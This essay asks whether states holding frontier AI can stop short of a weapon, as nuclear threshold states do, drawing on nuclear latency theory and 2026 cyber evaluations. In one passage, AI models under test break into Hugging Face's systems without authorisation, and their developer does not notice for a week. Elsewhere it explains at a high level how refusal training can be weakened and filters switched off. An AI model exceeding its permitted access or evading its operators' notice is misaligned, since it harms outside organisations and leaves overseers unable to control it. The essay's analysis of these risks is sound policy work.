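# Whether states can stop short of a weapon in AI as nuclear threshold states do

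## What nuclear threshold status is and how it can reassure rivals

A nuclear threshold state is a country that could build a nuclear weapon soon after deciding to, but has not built one. Some of these countries deliberately let rivals see that they could build a bomb and are choosing not to. A state with the most capable AI models might be able to do the same, holding a technology of great military value while visibly stopping short of a weapon. But the model might already amount to military power as soon as its developer finishes training it. The comparison has to start with the nuclear case, because threshold status depends on how long a bomb takes to build and which parts of the work have a peaceful use.

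Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many more have been able to make them. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024), a study of countries that could build bombs and choose not to, gives Brazil, Germany and Japan as examples. In a talk on the book, Fuhrmann, a political scientist, counted 33 countries, with or without nuclear weapons, that have developed the technology for making bomb material since the 1940s.

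### From reactor fuel to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. States have used two kinds, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and both can come from plants that also serve a civilian energy program. Gas centrifuges spin a uranium compound at high speed to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), that share is usually under 5 percent for power reactors, up to 20 percent for some research reactors, and about 90 percent for weapons.

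Reactor fuel is closer to bomb-grade uranium than those percentages suggest. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5 percent, ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms. Going from there to 90 percent requires removing only about 130 more, and a plant that starts at 60 percent, the level Iran reached, has to remove about 4. Most of the work of making bomb-grade uranium is therefore done by the time the uranium is reactor fuel. The plutonium route also overlaps with civilian nuclear power. Plutonium forms in ordinary fuel as a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel.

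Countries have needed about six years on average to show that they could enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and about ten to produce significant quantities of fissile material, according to the theoretical chapter of Fuhrmann's book, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. Of the eighteen countries that tried to develop centrifuges, seven succeeded, taking fifteen years on average to reach a large-scale plant. Iran took twenty-one. These times partly reflect how much a government wants the result. The United States had made little progress on either technology at the time of Pearl Harbor and had a deliverable weapon less than four years later.

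The remaining work has much less to do with generating electricity. The builders have to settle on a design, turn the enriched uranium into metal, cast and machine the metal into a core, and surround the core with high explosive that compresses it rapidly and evenly. Then they have to assemble the device and fit it to an aircraft or a missile. These steps and the time they take make up the weaponization gap. Fuhrmann describes the explosives work as single-use, and counts preparing a test site among the other overt moves toward a weapon. Civilian and weapons work still overlap somewhat. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article on Iran's strategy, cites American intelligence that Iran carried on some dual-use technical work relevant to weaponization after it halted its weapons program in 2003. Delivery systems are also a poor sign of weapons work, since many states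 already own suitable missiles for conventional war.

How long the gap lasts depends on what a state has done in advance. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, estimates that a state might make a bomb from roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Making finished metal components takes an estimated 7 to 10 days if the material is already metal, one to three weeks if it is a pure compound such as an oxide, one to three months if it is still inside irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months if it is low-enriched uranium. But the agency assumes that the state already has its workshops, has tested its processes, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the device. A state that has done none of this would need longer, and it can point to that extra time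 to reassure rivals.

Estimates for Iran show that building a bomb can take much longer than producing the uranium for it. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would probably need less than a week to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. For the remaining steps, the Congressional Research Service cites estimates of about a year, from a State Department official in 2022, and several months, from General Mark Milley in 2023. "Breakout time" can mean the time needed to produce the material or to build the weapon, so the same country could be a week or a year from breakout. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* stresses that the common definition covers producing enough uranium gas for one bomb but not building the bomb. Iran's current timeline is unclear after American and Israeli airstrikes in 2025 and 2026.

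Early assembly work needs only small, nondescript buildings, according to *Steps to Weaponization*, from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. Moving enriched uranium out of inspected sites would alert the IAEA, but Iran might wait to do that until two months before it finished a device. So the work that is hardest to justify as civilian is also the easiest to hide, and inspectors mostly watch the nuclear material.

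### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Nuclear latency is the capacity to build a nuclear weapon, whatever the state intends. It comes in degrees. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* places a uranium mine and a small research reactor toward the low end of the scale, and large enrichment plants, expertise in explosives and suitable missiles toward the high end. A state hedges when it deliberately keeps the option to build a weapon without building one, which the scholars Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran call "latency with intent". A threshold state has enough latency to build a weapon soon after deciding to, though there is no agreed technical cut-off. American intelligence estimated in 1999 that Japan would need a year to build a crude device, while other analysts' estimates range from less than six months to two years.

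Capacity alone does not determine how rivals behave. In the early 1980s Argentina and Belgium could have built a bomb in about the same time, and Belgium might have finished first. Argentina was working on fissile material, and other governments worried that it would build a bomb. Belgium had stopped running its pilot reprocessing plant in 1974, and Fuhrmann finds no indication that the prospect of a Belgian bomb affected Belgium's relations with any other country.

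### The promise inside a threat

To deter a rival is to dissuade it from doing something by making the act look futile or too harmful to the rival. Fuhrmann lists three requirements. The defender must have the capability to deny the rival its gains or to hurt it. The threat must be credible, meaning that the defender might carry it out. The rival must also believe that it won't be punished if it leaves things as they are.

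Assurance creates that last belief, though theorists often leave it implicit. The economist Thomas Schelling made it explicit in 1966, writing that the threat "One more step and I shoot" deters only with the unspoken addition "And if you stop I won't." In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he also argued that a victim's pain has to appear to depend on what the victim does. A rival who expects to suffer either way has no reason to hold back.

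States that already have nuclear weapons seldom have trouble assuring rivals that they will be spared if they comply. If Russia threatened a nuclear strike over the seizure of Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, Washington might doubt the threat, but it would hardly expect a strike if it left Kaliningrad alone. A state that threatens to build its first bomb has a harder time, because its rival may suspect that it will build the bomb regardless. Any step that makes the threat more believable also gives the rival more reason for that suspicion.

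### Fuhrmann's theory of deterrence without a bomb

Fuhrmann identifies three ways in which an unarmed state can still deter with its nuclear program. In deterrence by proliferation, the state threatens to build weapons, though not necessarily to use them, if a rival takes an action it opposes. In March 1977 the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned that his country would arm with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and added that whether this happened depended least of all on Yugoslavia. Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt had similarly threatened in 1961 to secure atomic weapons if Israel built them. Possession alone can punish the rival because it limits what the rival can later do by force, exposes it to accidents and unauthorized launches, and may embarrass the leader who provoked the state into arming.

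Deterrence by delayed attack goes further, with the state threatening to assemble a bomb after fighting starts and use it in the same war. The threat has some plausibility because governments tend to consider nuclear use late in a conflict, when conventional forces have failed them. No credible observer thinks Japan has a bomb, for example, but China or North Korea could not be sure of ending a long war with Japan before it had one.

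Deterrence by doubt works when rivals are unsure whether the state has already armed. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash program to produce a crude nuclear weapon by the following April. The program failed, and the American-led coalition won the ground war in February. But General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander, had worried that Iraq might use a nuclear device against his advancing troops.

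The mechanisms have different weaknesses. A threat to build nuclear weapons is fairly easy to believe but fairly mild, and it needs the most assurance that the state won't carry it out unprovoked. Rivals worry less about an unprovoked attack with nuclear weapons, but the threat of one, though much more severe, is harder to believe.

All of them face the same obstacles, to varying degrees. Punishment comes late, so an attacker may not think of it, may discount it, or may expect to win before it arrives. Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in 1939 in little more than a month, and probably no country without nuclear weapons today could assemble one in days. Breaking out also harms the state that does it. It takes money and risks sanctions and damaged alliances, and the state can carry out the threat only once. The attempt may also cause instability by provoking a preventive attack (one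 meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later) or an arms race. Fuhrmann and his colleague Sarah Kreps found eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which states seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants. Some theorists, including Kenneth Waltz, thought the instability outweighed any benefit.

Fuhrmann thinks that states can reduce these problems if they have a working enrichment or reprocessing program that their rivals know about, and if the stakes are high. Such a program shortens the delay, and because it is expensive and uses up diplomatic goodwill, it shows that the state is serious about its option. It also tends to be spread over many sites, which makes it harder to destroy. Brazil, for example, has nine sensitive fuel-cycle facilities in addition to its reactors. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, the stakes were low,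 so nobody had reason to expect Japan to respond by building a bomb.

The remaining condition is restraint. The state has to persuade others that it will stay unarmed as long as nobody attacks or threatens it. It can ratify and comply with the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and it can avoid work on weapon explosives or a test site. Deterrence by proliferation requires restraint because the promise not to build is half of the bargain. For the other mechanisms, restraint mainly lowers the risk of provoking an attack. It also undermines deterrence by doubt, because a state that convincingly shows it has no bomb cannot also frighten rivals with the thought that it might have one. Fuhrmann expects the benefits to be small and unreliable even when the conditions hold, and his statistical results are broadly in line with the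 theory.

### How much capability is too much

In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) studied a related use of latency, in which a state demands concessions in exchange for not building a bomb. This is called compellence because the state wants its target to change its behavior, not just maintain the status quo. During the Cold War, Japanese officials used the prospect of an unrestricted nuclear program to press Washington for the return of Okinawa. In the early 1990s, North Korea threatened to produce plutonium for weapons unless it got energy assistance.

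A state in this position has to show that it is willing to build the bomb and that it will stop if it gets what it asked for. The threat is hard to believe if the state has too little capability. As the state moves closer to a weapon, the threat becomes more believable, but the promise to stop becomes less so, and the signals needed to support that promise require greater sacrifices. Volpe concluded that leverage peaks between these extremes, and his studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea consistently put the peak at the ability to produce fissile material. His 2023 book, as summarized in New Books Network's *Leveraging Latency*, reaches the same conclusion from four countries, including West Germany.

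Fuhrmann and Volpe agree that fissile material matters most but disagree about the effect of going further. Volpe holds that a state which can both produce the material and make it into a weapon will struggle to convince anyone that it will stop. Fuhrmann replies that the state can still persuade rivals by complying with treaties and abstaining from work that is useful only for weapons, and he predicts that being closer to a bomb generally brings more influence. Some of the difference arises because they study different demands, and it is easier to ask rivals for restraint than for a concession such as the return of Okinawa, which Japan sought. But deterrence by proliferation also requires a credible promise to stop, and Volpe himself has suggested that the tension may trouble latent deterrence too. They therefore still disagree on an empirical question, which is how much a state can reassure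 rivals by leaving a weapon unfinished when it could finish it in weeks. Iran is the obvious hard case for Fuhrmann, because its program drew the attack it was supposed to deter.

### What the gap gives each side

The weaponization gap lets a hedging state reassure rivals by leaving specific steps undone. It can stop enriching uranium at 5 percent and decline to cast uranium metal, test explosives or prepare a test site. Rivals learn more from this restraint than from a statement of peaceful intent, because it keeps the state further from a weapon it may one day want. A state bent on a bomb would make the same statement, since doing so requires no sacrifice.

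The gap between threshold status and a weapon gives rivals time to respond. A government that sees a neighbor open an enrichment plant can inspect, bargain or impose sanctions before it has to choose between bombing the plant and living with a nuclear-armed neighbor. It expects that the neighbor will need months to build a weapon and may be caught doing so. Diplomats have negotiated over the length of this gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* records that Iran needed two to three months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb before the 2015 agreement limited its program, and that compliance raised this to a year. The figure covered only Iran's declared plants, though American officials thought Iran would more likely use secret ones.

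A long breakout time reassures a rival only if the rival also believes that the other state might stop short of a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* points out that a breakout estimate gives a time frame for intervention and measures capability, not intent. A rival that expects breakout to take twelve months could use that time to negotiate or to launch an air raid. If its government sees the bomb as inevitable, it will mostly treat a long gap as time to attack. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, defended the destruction of Iraq's reactor in 1981 by arguing that Saddam Hussein would have had atomic bombs if Israel had sat by.

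### How an AI model is made, run and restricted

AI models also go through several steps before anyone can use them. The developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, computers feed the network text, have it predict what comes next, compare the prediction with the actual text, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of word fragments, on thousands of specialized chips, for weeks or months. Further training rewards helpful answers, working code and completed tasks, so that the model can follow instructions and operate software as well as predict text. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

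Training produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can copy them and run the model. Running a model is called inference, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, although serving millions of users or running thousands of copies at once still takes a great many chips.

Developers restrict their models with several safeguards. Refusal training changes the weights so that the model declines certain requests. Filters are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers. Access rules determine who may use which version. Filters and access rules apply only on the developer's own systems, so they do not restrict someone who runs a copy elsewhere. Refusal training remains in a copy because it is part of the weights, but a person who has the weights can often weaken it with a modest amount of further training.

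A state with an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel must still cast metal, test explosives and assemble a device before it has a bomb. Whether a trained AI model is comparable depends on what work remains before an armed force can use it, how long that work takes, and whether outsiders could tell that the state had not done it.

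## The view that frontier AI has no stage short of a weapon

On one view, a state with a frontier AI model has no further step to take that is comparable to turning reactor fuel into a bomb. The same weights serve civilian and military users, and dangerous skills arise as by-products of general ability. The machines that trained the model can immediately run a great many copies of it, and the developer can put those copies to military use without outsiders noticing. If all of this is true, a state cannot reassure its rivals by stopping short of a weapon, because the model can already be used as one.

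Different writers make different parts of this argument, but *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on why firms and governments fail to coordinate, makes nearly all of it. It describes civilian and military AI as "identical technologies with different deployment contexts" and concludes that nobody could restrict one while permitting the other. It treats civilian and military nuclear programs as partly separable because inspectors can monitor enrichment levels. Complete inseparability is a strong claim, and some of the steps behind it are better supported than others.

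### The same weights for every user

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues for the research organization RAND, Brundage calls AI dual-use by definition because he sees it as simply the ability to solve a very wide range of problems with software. The purity of enriched uranium gives inspectors some idea of its purpose, but the weights of a general model give no such clue. A model that can plan deliveries for a supermarket can also plan supplies for an army, and both might run identical copies.

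*The GPT Dilemma* (2024) predicts that outsiders will find it harder to separate civilian from military capabilities as models improve, for three reasons. More general models are harder to classify as civilian or military. Their broad knowledge is useful to both civilian and military users. Outsiders are also unsure what a model can do in military use, because developers often test civilian applications openly while armed forces usually test theirs in secret. In a paper on international security, OpenAI distinguishes general models that plan and reason from narrow systems for jobs such as image recognition, but observes that general models are taking over specialized functions.

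An armed force that uses the same weights as other users may still add its own data, software and further training before it relies on the model. That work might amount to a separate stage, but it starts from a finished model that already has most of the relevant skills.

### Skills that nobody set out to build

To repair a security flaw, a programmer has to find it and work out what would trigger it. An attacker needs the same knowledge. A developer that trains a model to write and debug code better is therefore likely to make it better at hacking as well, even without intending to.

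The evidence for this step is mostly indirect. A model's skill can be measured by how long human experts would need for the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of such tasks in cybersecurity doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. It derived a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering in general from the results of METR, a research nonprofit. Hacking and programming skill should grow at about the same rate if one comes from the other, but the rates would also match if developers trained hard for both. The evidence is also limited because the institute has few long tasks.

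If the by-product claim is right, nobody has to make a decision equivalent to starting a nuclear weapons program. Nuclear states also acquire part of their capability this way, because a plant that makes reactor fuel does most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. But engineers do not learn to build an implosion device by running a power station. A government has to order work on the device separately, and it can show restraint by not doing so.

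The argument is strongest for cyberattacks, because the software a model writes and the commands it issues can be the attack itself. It is weaker for chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced attackers. Even if the model made their work faster, those attackers would still need a laboratory, materials and a means of delivery to have a usable weapon.

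### From one model to 290,000 copies

Training a frontier model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained it can run many copies once training ends. As a rough example, suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its machines perform about 5.8 × 10^19 useful operations a second. Running a model generally uses chips less efficiently than training does, so suppose the machines manage only a tenth of that rate, or 5.8 × 10^18 operations a second.

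Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for every active parameter (a weight it uses for that token). A model with 200 billion active parameters therefore needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token, or 2 × 10^13 operations a second for a copy that produces 50 tokens a second. Dividing the available rate of operations by this figure gives roughly 290,000 copies.

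These inputs are assumptions, not measurements of any particular model. Doubling the number of active parameters, for example, would halve the number of copies. The calculation also leaves out memory limits and the extra computation that long documents require. But if paying customers were using nine-tenths of this capacity, the developer could still run 29,000 copies.

The owner of a training cluster can get working copies of a trained model by loading its weights and starting the software. Reactor operators can remove fuel early to get plutonium better suited to weapons, but no way of running a reactor produces warheads.

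How much power the copies add depends on the problem. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) considers tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring large numbers, which could break widely used codes. Generous and Cook work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, where Pruet is a guest scientist. They suppose that six mathematicians might produce one promising new approach to factoring in a very good year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. They estimate that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Even if each attempt has a tiny chance of success, a huge number of attempts may be worth making.

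But most of those attempts might fail for the same reason, since every copy has the same weights. Generous and colleagues also stress that no theory predicts what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer would discover, and that a country can find out only by trying. So the number of copies does not measure military power as a count of warheads does, and a rival that knew the number would still not know what the copies could achieve.

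### A change of use that outsiders cannot see

A data center contains the same chips whether the copies of a model running on them are reviewing contracts or looking for flaws in another country's power grid. The operator switches the copies from one task to the other by giving them new instructions and connecting them to different tools and networks. Kreps, a political scientist, notes that AI lacks visible indicators comparable to missile counts. The important progress happens inside datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the first limits of comparing AI to nuclear weapons.

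Even a developer may not notice what its models are doing. In several tests during 2026, models breached the systems of real organizations although nobody had decided to use them as weapons. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later. OpenAI then paused new model training for two weeks, monitored its agents more closely and isolated its test environments more thoroughly.

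The Hugging Face breach is good evidence that models can carry out real intrusions without a separate program to weaponize them, and that the machines' owner can miss it. It is weaker evidence that a state with such a model has a weapon. A military commander wants to choose an attack's target and timing and to stop it once it has served its purpose, and OpenAI had no such control over the breach.

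AI also differs less from nuclear technology on this point than on the others. Bomb assembly is easy to hide too, and outsiders can observe some of what AI requires, such as large data centers and their chips. But a civilian AI developer needs the same equipment in the same quantities, whereas a power company has no use for uranium enriched to 90 percent.

### What the 2026 cyber tests found

The AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a corporate network of many computers. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps, which the designers grouped into nine milestones. The model surveys the network, exploits flaws, steals passwords and other credentials, moves from machine to machine and takes programs apart to see how they work.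 The institute estimates that the whole attack would take human experts about 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the simulation. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, but it got stuck on ordinary computer systems before reaching that equipment.

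The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Anthropic had not announced a new model between the two rounds of testing, and the institute notes that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its estimates. A state or a company may therefore pass some level of dangerous capability during routine improvements.

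Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the institute expects that larger budgets would have improved the results. The 290,000 copies in the earlier calculation would process about 1.25 trillion tokens a day, enough for about 12,500 attempts at the full budget. A model that succeeds in only three out of ten attempts is much more dangerous at this scale, as long as failed attempts do not alert the defenders.

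That condition did not matter in the tests, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and models were not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. They also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

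*RangeFactory* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested frontier models on 1,148 automatically generated simulated networks in which the attacker must use each captured machine to reach the next. The models were substantially better at breaking in than at sustaining the attack through later parts of the network. A state that wants to disable an adversary's military communications would have to do both.

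OpenAI has made a stronger claim for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for rating dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and devise new ways to attack them without step-by-step human direction. The institute's simulations left out defended systems. But OpenAI is assessing its own product, and a military operation involves more than finding and exploiting flaws. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100 percent on one test of exploitation skills and 42.4 percent on another, so the result depends a good deal on the test.

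Commentators disagree about what such results mean. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, calls Mythos a weapon and argues that it offers nearly anyone a power to coerce that only the strongest governments used to have. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records a skeptical reply, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its launch. This is a fair objection to the idea that such a model gives every customer a strategic weapon. It is a weaker objection to the claim about states, which may have unrestricted versions, experienced operators and reasons to hold back an attack until a crisis.

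### Whether only the access settings remain

Developers now offer the same model to different users with different restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 has filters, called classifiers, that detect cyber requests and pass them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that, because of these filters, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 did far better at skills such as developing exploits.

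OpenAI released Astra in a similar way. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organizations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT customers within days. The public version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but refuses to create exploits. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, only a group of testers can use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and a program called Daybreak Blue will later extend access to more defenders. Although the company rates Astra as critically capable of cyberattacks, it also sells everyday assistants based on the model, the always-on agents that OpenAI (2026) calls dots.

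The restrictions can be fairly elaborate. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes an earlier program in which users proved their identity and got more powerful features at higher levels of verification. But removing such restrictions takes nothing like the engineering needed to get from reactor fuel to a bomb. A developer that wants to give a military customer the full model can switch off the classifiers, approve the account and, if necessary, train the model to refuse less.

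The remaining step for the model itself is therefore close to a change of settings, but a cyberattack requires more than the model. OpenAI's description of Astra assumes the right tools and access, and the AI Security Institute supplied both in its tests. An actual operation also needs a target worth attacking, a way into its network, some means of hiding the attacker's identity, and people who can use what the attack obtains. Intelligence services in the major powers already have much of this, so changing the settings may be most of what they have left to do. A state without such a service has considerably more to do. Weapons that move or explode also need hardware, which the model cannot provide by itself.

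The settings also often belong to a company. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a consortium that included Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, as CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* recounts, the company chose the members. A government that wanted the unrestricted model for its armed forces would have to buy it, negotiate for it or compel the company to provide it. This could cause delay, but the delay would give a rival government little reassurance, since the company and its government customer could settle the matter in private.

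### What a model can do and what rivals assume

The evidence supports the claim that frontier models can carry out parts of a serious cyberattack, but it does not show that a state already holds that ability as military power. The United States has many of the leading AI developers, yet Generous and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that it had little ability to use the most powerful models for a broad range of important defense needs. They blamed a shortage of computing infrastructure and slow procurement, among other things.

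A rival government may count them anyway. Kreps argues that states tend to assume the worst when they cannot tell defensive from offensive measures, and that AI makes this worse because its capabilities are so hard to verify. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, emphasizes that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds that a foreign government may overestimate how closely a private developer works with its home government. The paper cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The analysts treated the company's achievement as an extension of American state power, although the program could only play Go.

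The view that AI has no stage short of a weapon can be partly wrong about models and still be right about how rivals will behave. But it would go too far to say that rivals must always assume the worst. In the early 1980s, Belgium could have built a bomb about as quickly as Argentina, but other governments worried only about Argentina. They judged capability in light of what else they knew about each country, and governments can judge AI models in the same way. But Belgium had closed its pilot reprocessing plant, a step that others could see, and a state with a frontier model may have nothing similar to close unless it also gives up the civilian uses.

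One way to distinguish models from weapons is to define weapons by their effects. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes that governments test for the specific abilities that would make a system a weapon, instead of inferring danger from its size or the computation used to train it. On this definition, many capable models would not be weapons, and the sweeping version of the no-stage view would be false. A developer could still build a weapon without intending to, as the two rounds of tests on Mythos Preview suggest. An outsider would also need access to the model, or to honest test results, to know whether it was a weapon.

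A state could also stop before it trains a frontier model. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, borrow the idea of nuclear latency and take Japan as their example. They recommend that European countries maintain the computers, data and expertise needed to build a "good enough" model quickly if a crisis cuts off their access to foreign ones. In the meantime, Europe would adapt models whose weights are publicly available. They propose this because Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier, and their aim is to protect it from disruption and coercion, not to reassure rivals. The leading AI powers would give up much more by making the same choice. They would have to do without a frontier model's civilian benefits or buy them from someone else, whereas a country that stops at reactor fuel still gets all of its electricity.

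## The view that AI models still have to be turned into military power

A state could have a frontier model and still be some way from using it in war. On this view AI does have a weaponization gap, because a trained model still has to be made into something armed forces can rely on. They have to buy the model, install it on secure networks, connect it to military data and test it. They also have to train people to use it and revise their doctrine, the agreed principles by which a force fights. For some purposes they need drones, sensors or missiles as well.

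### Why armed forces adopt new technology slowly

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, asked why some states adopt a military innovation while others that know about it do not. He pointed to two factors, financial intensity and organizational capital. Financial intensity is the money a state needs to adopt the innovation, which is lower when civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Organizational capital is a force's ability to change how it works. It tends to be lower in old organizations that define their purpose narrowly and rarely experiment. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both money and organizational capital. Britain's navy pioneered them during the First World War, but the American and Japanese navies did more to build a way of fighting around them.

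A frontier model is fairly cheap for an armed force because commercial customers help pay for it, but the force still has to reorganize to use it. A planning staff that lets a model draft orders has to decide who checks them and who is responsible for mistakes, and it may have to abolish jobs that officers have spent their careers preparing for.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader argument about the civilian economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing new methods and models from developing products, and both from adoption and diffusion, in which people start using the products and organizations rearrange their work. They expect diffusion to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions change slowly. One of their precedents is electricity, which didn't clearly raise productivity until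 nearly forty years after the first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and methods around it. But Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument applies to armed forces only by analogy. It could fail in wartime, when a government may accept errors that a hospital would not.

People who have tried to bring AI into armed forces describe similar problems. For *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for OpenAI, and many named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared the problem to sitting down to a feast with one's jaw wired shut.

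Still, some military use began early. According to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Defense Department started using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, the year after Anthropic released the first public version. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* later reported wartime use, with humans making the final decisions. An armed force can evidently put a model to some use within about a year of its release. Reorganizing around the model is a much larger job, and how much of it a state has to finish depends on what the state wants to achieve.

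### What it would take to overcome a nuclear deterrent

The most demanding aim is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for a state to keep imposing its preferred outcomes on all rivals. A rival can resist such pressure on the matters it cares about most if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. An article in Lawfare, an online magazine on national security law, therefore calls nuclear deterrence the most important element of the race for advanced AI, ahead of the AI itself.

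In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to defeat a second strike. The attacker can destroy the rival's whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It can disable the networks that carry orders to the rival's nuclear forces. Or it can build missile defenses good enough to stop whatever the rival fires back.

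A splendid first strike has to destroy almost every target, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a rival has 5 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If these chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 105 is 0.99^105, or about 35 percent. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need to reduce the chance of missing each target to about 1 in 10,000. Real failures would probably be linked, since a trick that hides one launcher may hide many. At any given hit rate, that makes destroying every target more likely, but one undetected trick could also leave the rival with a large force.

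Nuclear command networks are hard to disable completely. The American system has more than 150 components, including satellites, radars and mobile command posts, and some command bunkers in other countries lie about 700 meters underground. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may instruct the captain to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

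Missile defenses would have to track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at twenty times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads, all in under half an hour. Winter-Levy puts the cost of one American proposal at about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A rival whose missiles were blocked might still send a weapon by sea or smuggle one in.

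A leader would also have to trust the plan without testing it first. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president might doubt the claim, and might refuse to risk American cities on it even if he believed it. Nobody can rehearse an attack on every submarine at once, and trying out malicious software on a rival's command network could look like the start of a war. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon likewise argues that a disarming strike would be unreliable even with very advanced AI, because it is complex, it lacks real tests, and the defender could respond in many ways.

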